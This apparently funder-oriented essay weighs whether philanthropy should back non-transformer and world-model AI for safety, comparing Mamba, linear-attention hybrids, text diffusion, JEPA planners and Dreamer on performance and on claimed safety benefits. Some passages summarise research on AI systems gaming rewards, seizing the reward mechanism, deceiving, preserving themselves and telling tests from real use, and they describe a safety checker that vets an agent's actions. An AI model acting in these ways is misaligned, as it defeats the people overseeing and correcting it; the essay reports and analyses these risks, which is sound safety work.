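# Funding non-transformer and world-model AI for safety: the performance bet and the safety bet

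## What is being proposed, and the two bets it rests on

Nearly all frontier AI systems, today's most capable general-purpose systems, are transformers, a kind of neural network. Developers train them first to predict text, then to carry out tasks. Some researchers think a different design would be easier to make safe, and they ask philanthropists to help fund it. Many of their proposals centre on a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. A grant for such work rests on two bets. The first is that the design will become good and cheap enough for developers to use. The second is that it will then be safer than the mainstream design.

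### How developers make a frontier language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most leading general-purpose models now use one kind of network, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

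A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In its distinctive step, attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's list. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into proportions, and blends the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. This lets the list for the word "it" take in information from a noun forty words back. Another step then processes each token's list separately, and the two steps repeat dozens of times. Finally, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token.

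Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so an open model makes a better example. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models together with their data and code. The largest has about 375 billion weights in 61 layers and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. Its pre-training consisted of predicting the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. In symbols, training of this kind lowers the quantity

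−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after the tokens before it. The quantity is large when the model gave low probability to what actually came next. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a table of facts; whatever helps prediction ends up in the weights. The team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and lengthened the passages the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

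Reinforcement learning then turns a model that continues text into one that completes tasks. The *K2-Horizon* team trained separate copies of the large model for five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A component called a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model by combining their weights, and finished by training it on demonstrations. Many developers also train models to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer, and surround them with software that provides memory, a web browser and other tools. A model equipped this way, which the industry calls an agent, can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

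Both halves of this recipe worry some safety researchers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger partly to reinforcement learning. A reward only roughly specifies what people want, so a capable agent may earn it without doing what they intended. The agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later, or gain control of the mechanism that issues the reward. The paper traces the rest of the danger to imitation, because a model that learns from human text can pick up human deception and self-preservation. Such faults are hard to check for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood and notes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the world-model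 company AMI Labs, criticizes the capability of language models instead. In remarks reported by Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he called them useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. A funder should not count this as an argument about safety.

### Three changes that go by the name "alternative architecture"

Strictly, an architecture is the structure of a model's computation. Used loosely, "alternative architecture" can mean a change to the network that processes a sequence, to what developers train that network to predict, or to how the finished system chooses its actions. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others.

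Solar Open 2, a Korean language model with 250 billion weights, is an example of changing only the network. Its developers replaced part of the usual attention with linear attention, which requires less computation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this helped extend the usable context from 128,000 tokens to a million. The product is still a language model. Changing the network does not change what training rewards or what it imitates, which are the concerns of Bengio and colleagues.

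A transformer can also replace another architecture. DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play Atari games inside a learned model of them, used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) mentions a variant in which Chen and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and left the method for learning to act unchanged.

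Other projects keep the transformer and change what it predicts. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, a model card, describes a Google DeepMind system that reuses the architecture of the language model Gemma 4 but produces text by diffusion: it generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, where an ordinary language model writes one token after another. A larger departure is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. An encoder converts video into lists of numbers, known as a representation. The developers hide parts of a clip, and a predictor has to supply the representation of the missing parts. Training reduces the difference

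‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, E′ is a slowly updated copy of it, P is the predictor, and the bars add up the absolute differences over the hidden parts. The system never has to predict a word or a pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Despite the word "architecture" in the name, the encoder and the predictor are both transformers.

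How a system chooses actions is a separate matter again. A language-model agent produces its next action as it produces any other text. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field since revised to cover newer systems, puts it this way: in a language model, the world model and the policy, the part that selects actions, are the same model. Assran and colleagues keep them apart. They added a second transformer, with about 300 million weights, and trained it on under 62 hours of robot video to predict the next representation from the current one and an action. To move a robot arm, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner, the part that searches over possible actions, then looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T that makes

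‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

as small as possible. Here s is the arm's position, z is the representation of the present camera image, and z_goal is that of the picture. The search samples many sequences at random, keeps the ones whose predicted result lies closest to the goal, samples again around those, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new image, and plans afresh. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same procedure with a larger predictor and data from many kinds of robot. So does *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), whose predictor is a small transformer of six layers.

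This arrangement is attractive for safety because the objective is an explicit term that an engineer can read and change, and no reward shaped the choice of action. But a system with a world model may not be built this way. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has a transformer world model that simulates the video game Minecraft. Its actions come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, inside the simulation, to maximise a learned reward, so there are the same grounds to fear reward-seeking as with a language model. A system labelled "JEPA" can also lack this arrangement. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes a robot controller made up of two transformers, one for the scene and one for actions. Predicting the future shapes the controller during training, but when the robot has to move, the action network generates the movement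 directly, without searching over predicted outcomes.

Most proposals made on safety grounds change what a system predicts or how it chooses actions. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without having goals, and they intend to build it with existing probabilistic deep learning methods. A funder who excluded anything containing a transformer would therefore exclude much of the field. Even a very good result about a substitute for attention would also provide almost no evidence about whether a planner with a visible objective is safer than a policy trained on rewards.

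### What people mean by "world model"

The phrase "world model" causes as much confusion as "architecture". *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the company computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that it "is quickly becoming a buzzword". Two surveys from the same summer, *World Models* (2026) and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), find that the field has no agreed definition.

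The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality. The term's technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning. When an agent takes an action a, the world moves from a state s to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. A world model, in this sense, is the agent's learned estimate of those probabilities. LeCun similarly defines it as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions. Dreamer 4 and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 are both world models in this sense. This sense matters most for safety proposals because a system that can predict what an action will do can in principle reject the action beforehand.

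Companies also use "world model" for generators of video and 3D scenes. World Labs counts three kinds of world model: renderers, which output pixels for people to look at; simulators, which output the underlying geometry and physics; and planners. Most safety proposals instead treat the planner as a separate part that consults the model. To illustrate a renderer's limits, World Labs describes an aerial film of a city in which the buildings look flawless but fall apart if a viewer tries to drive through the streets. The company's product, Marble, turns a text or image prompt into a 3D scene along with solid surfaces that a physics program can use. *World Models* would instead use the name "generative world simulators" for systems that produce realistic footage without supporting decisions, since such systems can be useless for judging whether an action is dangerous.

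A third sense of "world model" is mathematical. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for systems that come with proofs, requires a world model precise enough for a verifier to check it against a formal statement of what counts as safe. The states, the actions and the rule P(s′ | s, a) must be written in a form that supports proof, and learned models rarely meet this requirement. V-JEPA 2, for example, represents each frame as about 360,000 numbers (1,408 at each position in a 16 by 16 grid), none of them labelled "cup" or "person". The world model in Scientist AI is closer to this mathematical sense, because it would generate theories to explain data and attach probabilities to them. A proposal that claims the precision of a formal model but cites the progress of video generators is using evidence from a different field.

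### The two bets

The performance bet is that an alternative design can become good and cheap enough for developers to use it instead of, or alongside, the mainstream design. World Labs describes a version of this bet that the field has been making since the late 1980s, namely that a rich enough model of the world is all an agent needs to see, build and act. That bet is not about safety. The safety bet is that the design, once capable, would be easier to align, verify or understand.

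The two bets need different evidence. V-JEPA 2 brought a robot's gripper to within four centimetres of a target, which supports the performance bet a little. That result doesn't show whether a picture of the goal captures what the person wanted, or what the planner would do if the quickest route to the goal ran through something fragile. Dreamer 4 shows that a system can support the performance bet without supporting the safety bet. It was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it did so by maximising reward, the approach Bengio and colleagues want to get away from.

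Safe behaviour in a weak system is also poor evidence for the safety bet, because a planner that controls one arm on a table can do little harm, whatever its design. The bet needs a safety advantage that lasts as systems become more capable. Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI would have one. They argue that more computing power would bring its answers closer to a single correct solution, whereas they cite experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception with more training. Their argument for Scientist AI is theoretical, and no system yet exists at a scale that would test it.

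The two bets are linked in one respect. A planner that relies on a world model to avoid harm needs accurate predictions of harm, so poor performance can ruin the safety case, though good performance can't establish it. If a design performs well but turns out not to be safer, the funder has paid for faster progress in AI capabilities. Developers probably won't adopt a design that is safer but performs poorly. The value of a grant therefore depends on the chance that both bets succeed and on the harm done if only the performance bet does.

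### Replacing frontier models or checking them

How much performance the first bet requires depends on the job the design is meant to do. A design meant to replace frontier models has to come close enough to them in ability and cost that a developer would consider switching. It has to match language-model agents at programming, research and office work, while those agents keep improving.

A design meant to check frontier models does not have to do as much as one meant to replace them, because it has to recognise dangerous results but not write the program or devise the plan itself. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of checking among the main uses of Scientist AI, along with helping human scientists and helping to build more advanced AI safely. In their scheme, an ordinary agent proposes an action, the checker estimates the probability that it would cause various harms, and the system blocks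 it if the risk exceeds a limit that people have set. Developers could also adopt a checker without giving up the models they already sell, which removes the largest commercial obstacle to a replacement.

A checker can perform less well than a replacement would need to, but its performance still matters. An agent much more capable than its checker could propose something whose harm the checker fails to foresee. Every check also takes time and computing power, and developers have a reason to switch off a checker that blocks too many harmless actions. The safety bet becomes that the checker gives honest estimates and catches the actions that matter, rather than that a new system is itself safe to deploy. The agent underneath is still a mainstream model with all its faults. Bengio and colleagues offer the guardrail as a pragmatic measure in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks,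 but they say they would prefer work on systems that are not agents.

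## Replacing attention: how the rivals to the transformer perform

The most mature rivals to the transformer change only the network. Their developers still train them on the same kind of text, usually to predict the next token, but remove some or all of the attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. They do this because attention takes more computation per token as a text grows longer.

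### What attention costs

In a text of n tokens, an attention layer compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, or about n²/2 comparisons. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the comparisons. The model must also keep every key and value in memory for later tokens to use, in a key-value cache that grows in proportion to the length.

MiniMax M2, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives a sense of the amounts. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, lists its dimensions: 62 layers, each with 48 sets of queries and eight sets of keys and values, and a limit of 196,608 tokens. At that length, one set of queries in one layer requires about 19 billion comparisons, and the whole model more than 57 trillion. For the cache, suppose that each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers, and that each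 number takes two bytes. One token then needs

62 layers × 8 sets × 2 lists × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 254,000 bytes,

and a full window needs about 50 gigabytes. That is the memory for one conversation, and the chip has to read through all of it again to write each new token. Agents add to the problem, because an agent that works for hours builds up a long record. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the rise of agents as a reason to design networks around the cost of running them.

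### Keeping a summary instead of a record

A state-space model has no such cache. It carries forward a state, a set of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at each token:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ.

Here xₜ is the input from token t, hₜ is the state after that token, and yₜ is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B how the new input enters it, and C what the layer reads out. The millionth token takes no more computation to process than the tenth, but old information fades. If A is simply 0.99, an input from 500 tokens back keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than one per cent, of its strength. A value closer to 1 would preserve that input, but it would also preserve everything else, relevant or not.

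Mamba, a design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, makes the amount of forgetting depend on the current token. In its second version the update is

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ, with αₜ = exp(Δₜ A),

where A is now a negative number and the network computes Δₜ, Bₜ and the read-out Cₜ from the token itself. A large Δₜ pushes αₜ towards zero, so the layer forgets most of its state and records the new token strongly. A small Δₜ keeps αₜ near 1, and the token leaves little trace. With A = −1, for example, a Δₜ of 2 keeps 14% of the old state and a Δₜ of 0.01 keeps 99%. A trained network can therefore pass over filler and clear its state when the subject changes. Since the old state enters the update only through multiplication and addition, a chip can also process many tokens at once during training, which older recurrent networks did not allow.

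Because αₜ lies between 0 and 1, this update can shrink the state but never flip it. Mamba-2 therefore fails at parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, which requires a memory that flips each time a one appears. Lahoti and colleagues changed the update so that it can also rotate pairs of numbers in the state. Their Mamba-3 scored 100 out of 100 on parity, compared with 0.9 for Mamba-2.

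They also compared the designs on ordinary language tasks, training models of up to 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the transformer averaged 55.4% over seven tests, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4%, and a variant that does more arithmetic for each read of memory averaged 57.6%. At 512 tokens, Mamba-3 took about as long as a transformer of similar size to read a prompt and generate text, but at 16,384 tokens the transformer took nearly seven times as long.

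Models of 1.5 billion weights are tiny by frontier standards, so it matters whether the advantage holds in larger ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, an updated form of a recurrent network from 1997, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights and on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of text. For the same computing power, xLSTM consistently reached a lower prediction error. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original network. The larger problem is that average prediction error is a poor guide to what these networks do badly.

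### Where a fixed-size memory fails

A state of fixed size can distinguish only so many pasts. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a proof. Suppose the vocabulary has D tokens and a model has to repeat a random string of L of them. There are Dᴸ possible strings. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can get at most |S| of those strings right, so its error rate is at least

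1 − |S| / Dᴸ.

Copying a string of length L requires memory that grows in proportion to L. A transformer meets this requirement because its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by searching the original string for the last few tokens it wrote and then writing the token that follows them.

The proof alone would not worry an engineer much, because real states are large. For instance, each Mamba layer in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 64 heads, each holding a table of 64 by 128 numbers, for a total of 524,288 numbers (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). At 16 bits each, one layer's numbers could in principle encode a random text of more than 500,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The practical question is how much of that capacity a network learns to use.

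Jelassi and colleagues tested this with a phone book. They compared existing Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which had been trained on the same collection of text and ranged from about 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each prompt contained a list of invented names and numbers, two worked examples, and a question asking for one listed person's number. With 70 or more entries on the list, the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba model, which was nearly seven times its size, even though the Mamba models had lower prediction error on ordinary text. A funder who reads that a new network beats the transformer on prediction error, as xLSTM does, should ask for its recall scores as well.

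In another experiment, they trained small models to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what followed it. When the sequence to look for came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because it had to store everything without knowing what it would need. When the sequence came first, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly, because it could look for the match and ignore the rest. A state works well when a network can tell in advance what it will need, but a coding assistant that has read a large body of code often cannot tell.

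Newer designs have not closed the gap. Lahoti and colleagues ran recall tests on their own models of 1.5 billion weights, and included a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer. The scores are out of 100:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information (FDA) | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| Extracting information (SWDE) | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |

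Mamba-3 came close to the transformer at answering questions about a passage but fell far behind at extracting details from loosely structured documents. Adding a few attention layers removed the deficit. Lahoti and colleagues predict that developers will use layers like theirs mainly in hybrids with attention. Jelassi and colleagues had recommended such hybrids two years earlier.

### Linear attention and the turn to hybrids

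Linear attention arrives at a fixed-size state from the other direction, by simplifying attention itself. Ordinary attention converts the matches between a query and all the keys into proportions, and to do that it needs every key at hand. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains what happens without that conversion. The layer can then add up the keys and values as they arrive, in one table of numbers S:

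Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜ qₜ,

where kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the key, value and query of token t, and oₜ is the output. The work now grows in step with the length of the text, and the table stays the same size. But entries pile up. If a document first places a meeting in room 4 and later moves it to room 9, the table ends up holding a blend of both.

A correction called the delta rule deals with this. Before writing, the layer looks up what the table already returns for the new key, and stores only the difference:

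Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ,

with βₜ setting the strength of the correction. Room 9 then replaces room 4. Later versions also let old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet, which the Chinese model Qwen3-Next uses, has one rate of fading for each head, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each row of the table. The refinement is worth a modest amount. In the experiments that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, on models of 5 to 15 billion weights, switching from the first to the second raised mathematics scores by two to six percentage points.

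On 30 October 2025 two Chinese companies published opposite conclusions about replacing full attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented a model from Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi assistant, with 48 billion weights and three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. The model did better on every task evaluated than a version trained by the same recipe with full attention throughout. With a million tokens of context, it generated text up to six times as fast. It also needed up to 75% less cache, because three in four of its layers no longer have a cache that grows with the context.

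MiniMax returned to full attention after using linear attention, as it explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). Its engineers had found that linear attention worked well enough on ordinary prompts but lost accuracy in reasoning and in long exchanges, which are typical of agents' work. They concluded that efficient attention could not yet definitively beat full attention in a commercial product. Weak recall may show up only after many steps of a real task, so laboratory comparisons may understate the problem.

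### What runs at scale now

Kimi K3, a much larger model that Moonshot released in July 2026, did much to settle the disagreement. It has 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially Kimi Linear at production scale, and at that time by far the largest model with downloadable weights. According to Kimi's model card, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents and so should expose poor recall, K3 led with 74.7, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

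Moonshot conceded in its launch post on the Kimi website that K3 trailed those two models overall. It also reported a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over the earlier Kimi K2, but credited this to several changes together, including better data and a sparser network, so the figure doesn't show how much linear attention contributed.

Several other models, like K3, are hybrids that keep some attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers to route information between distant tokens. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion weights. NVIDIA kept this mix of layers in the October successors, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Solar Open 2 and the AliceAI model are also hybrids.

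Other companies have kept attention throughout but made it sparse, so the model compares each query with only a selected part of the earlier text. SemiAnalysis lists GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 among the leading open models that do this. MiniMax therefore did eventually move away from full attention, though by another route. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* presents the change as a way to reduce the computation that long texts require. The makers of the strongest closed models publish too little about their designs for outsiders to tell which approach they use.

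Hybrids also bring practical complications. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, a company saves the processed version and reuses it. An attention cache has an entry for every token, so the company can cut it off wherever two requests diverge, but a linear-attention state is a single running total from which earlier states can't be recovered. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, therefore saves a copy of K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Memory use still grows with the length of the text, though more slowly.

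### Writing in parallel: text diffusion

Text diffusion aims to reduce computation in a different way, by running the network fewer times. An ordinary language model runs the whole network once for each token it writes, so 256 tokens take 256 consecutive passes. In a common form of text diffusion, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a passage and train the network to fill them in from the rest. To write, the network starts with a block in which every token is hidden. It predicts a token for every position, keeps the most probable ones, and repeats this for the remaining gaps. If 32 passes are enough for a block of 256 tokens, the model needs an eighth as many passes as an ordinary language model.

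A network that fills several gaps at once can choose words that don't fit together. For example, if a sentence could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the network may write "New Angeles" because it picks both words in the same pass, each from its own probabilities. Extra passes reduce such errors but also reduce the saving from filling several gaps at once.

Diffusion does not require a new network architecture, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows. It changes the order in which a model produces text, but the model still learns by imitating people's writing. Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra produce text one token after another, so their success is not evidence that diffusion can compete at their scale.

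### A bet that companies are already making

The performance bet looks poor for networks with no attention. Their advantages appear in models of a few billion weights, and their weakness in recall affects the long, detailed tasks for which companies now sell AI. The bet has largely succeeded for hybrids. K3, a hybrid, came within a few points of the best closed models of its day on many tests. But donors had no part in that and would have little to add, because Moonshot and NVIDIA have commercial reasons to make long texts cheaper to process and budgets that no safety grant will match.

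A donor would not have bought any safety either. All but one of the replaced components that Raschka discusses in K3's architecture serve efficiency, and the exception improves accuracy slightly. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer says the computing power saved by the new attention and its software made possible more reinforcement learning, in which agents practised inside 51 million small virtual machines. A grant for more efficient attention could therefore have contributed to more of the training that worries Bengio and colleagues. A safety case for these networks would need other evidence, for instance that researchers can read their internal states more easily than a transformer's, or that less of the networks' reasoning is hidden.

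Any rival also has to compete with mainstream models that keep getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. At 13-fold a year, a design that starts out six times cheaper than the mainstream, and whose cost then stays the same, would lose its lead in a little over eight months. Over a three-year grant, the mainstream's cost would fall about 2,200-fold.

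Scores go out of date just as quickly. In July, Moonshot measured K3 against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Epoch AI was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Our latest work*. If a team promises to match today's frontier models in three years, developers will have replaced those models several times by then.

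## World models: how they work and how well they perform

Kimi K3 and the other hybrids still learn by predicting text. World models differ more from standard language models, and LeCun, their best-known advocate, expects the next big advance in AI to come from them rather than from language models. That claim was seriously tested in autumn 2026, when language models began to do well at controlling robots, the kind of work for which LeCun and others had proposed world models.

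### Learning to predict the effect of an action

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, Meta's video system, in two stages. In the first, they trained it to fill in the hidden parts of clips from 22 million videos. Its encoder had about a billion weights. The system couldn't yet predict the effects of an action, because internet video doesn't include a record of the actions that caused what it shows.

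For the second stage they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on four-second recordings of a robot arm, at four frames a second. At each frame k the predictor receives the encoded image zₖ, the arm's position sₖ and the action aₖ. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for the gripper. From these the predictor estimates the next encoded image, ẑₖ₊₁. Training reduces the average error over the 15 steps of a clip,

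(1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − E(xₖ₊₁)‖₁,

where xₖ₊₁ is the real next frame and E is the encoder. A second term feeds the predictor its own output and compares the result, two steps on, with the real frame. A planner has to chain predictions together in the same way, and small errors build up along the chain. The researchers used no information about rewards, about the task in each recording, or about whether the person operating the arm had succeeded.

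### Why the representation can collapse

A JEPA can reduce its error to zero without learning anything. If the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers c, the predictor only has to output c, and the error is ‖c − c‖ = 0. A cup on the table and a cup on the floor then have the same representation, so the representation is useless for planning. Researchers call this representational collapse. Ordinary language models avoid it because their targets are the actual words of a text, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

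V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of its encoder. Training adjusts the original encoder and the predictor to match the targets, but does not move the targets towards the predictions. *CF-JEPA* (2026) lists other ways that recent world models keep the encoder from giving the same output for every image. DINO-WM uses an encoder that someone else has already trained. PLDM adds a penalty called VICReg, which keeps the numbers in the representation varying from image to image and discourages them from duplicating one another. LeWorldModel (LeWM) uses a method called SIGReg to push the representations of many images, taken together, towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which identical outputs cannot match because they have no spread.

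### Planning by search

V-JEPA 2's planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In the robot tests, it tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, and choosing each action took 16 seconds on a single graphics chip. The planner planned only one step ahead, and one step could move the hand at most about 13 centimetres.

Looking one step ahead works for reaching towards a point, but not for picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere, because the gripper must first go to the cup. The researchers therefore divided such tasks into parts themselves. They gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and the system worked towards each one for a set number of steps.

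Assran and colleagues compared the planner with Octo, a robot model that they had trained further to imitate demonstrations. They used arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The average success rates were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
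| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This was a good result in 2025 for a system trained on under 62 hours of robot video, but the conditions were narrow. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, because the predictor has to infer from the image which way a movement will go. They also said that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

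### Practising inside the model: Dreamer

Dreamer 4 does not search when it acts, because its policy, the part that chooses actions, has already been trained inside a world model. Hafner and colleagues first trained the world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. They then trained the system to predict the players' actions and rewards, which were assigned for reaching milestones such as making a tool. Finally, they trained the policy on sequences generated by the world model. Each sequence starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next moment, the reward model scores it, and the cycle repeats. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less, while keeping the policy fairly close to how people play.

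Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away has about 5% of its full weight. Another part of the network estimates the reward that would come after the imagined sequence ends. In the game itself, the policy produces each action directly.

In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Experienced people take about 20 minutes to find one. Dreamer 4 also had a fixed series of prompts telling it which milestone to pursue next. It still did much better than an agent the researchers built from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An earlier Dreamer had already found diamonds without any human recordings, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), but it learned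 by playing the real game. Learning from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, matters for robots because a half-trained policy can damage a real machine by practising on it.

Dreamer 4 also supports one of LeCun's main ideas, that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. When Hafner and colleagues gave the world model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions of what an action would do reached 85% of full quality on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. (They set the scale so that 0% meant training with no actions and 100% meant training with all of them.)

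### Video generators such as Genie

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates video of a scene that responds to a user's controls. It covers far more varied scenes than Dreamer 4, but Hafner and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that models like it still had difficulty with the precise physics of how objects interact. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, and such models often needed many chips to simulate a single scene.

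A world model's realistic footage may not show what an action would do. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in their own model, Dreamer 4, although its memory reached back only 9.6 seconds, and five in the larger version of a rival model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built, presumably because players in its training videos often go on to build them.

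Planning with a video generator is also slow. Assran and colleagues adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos generator to control the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even with a tenth as many samples per round as V-JEPA 2, and it failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it. Generators have improved since then, but the highest score on What-If World, a 2026 test of causal prediction, was 52%, according to Techstrong's trade report *From Words to Worlds* (August 2026).

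### What the 2026 papers prove, and where the models fail

In late May 2026, LeCun and his collaborators posted two papers on world models. In one, they proved that a JEPA can recover the true state of a world, but in the other they found that current world models fail after a change of colour.

The proof comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* Suppose that a list z of variables, such as an object's position, speed and colour, describes the true state of a scene. A camera turns z into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a representation h(z). LeJEPA, the training method they study, reduces the average of

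‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

while keeping the representation Gaussian. Here z and z′ are the states behind two views of the same scene, such as two frames of a video. Now suppose that the variables are Gaussian too, and that each has a correlation of ρ between the two views. Any part of the representation that is a linear function of the variables keeps that correlation. A quadratic part keeps only ρ², and a cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the three figures are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since training favours representations that agree between views, the best one contains no quadratic or cubic parts. It holds the true variables, except for a rotation that can mix position, speed and colour within a single number.

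Klindt and colleagues also proved that within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. Whether a door is open or shut, for example, is not a Gaussian variable. The class is also narrow, because the variables must be independent and their statistics must stay the same over time. A cup in a robot's hand fails the independence condition because it moves with the hand.

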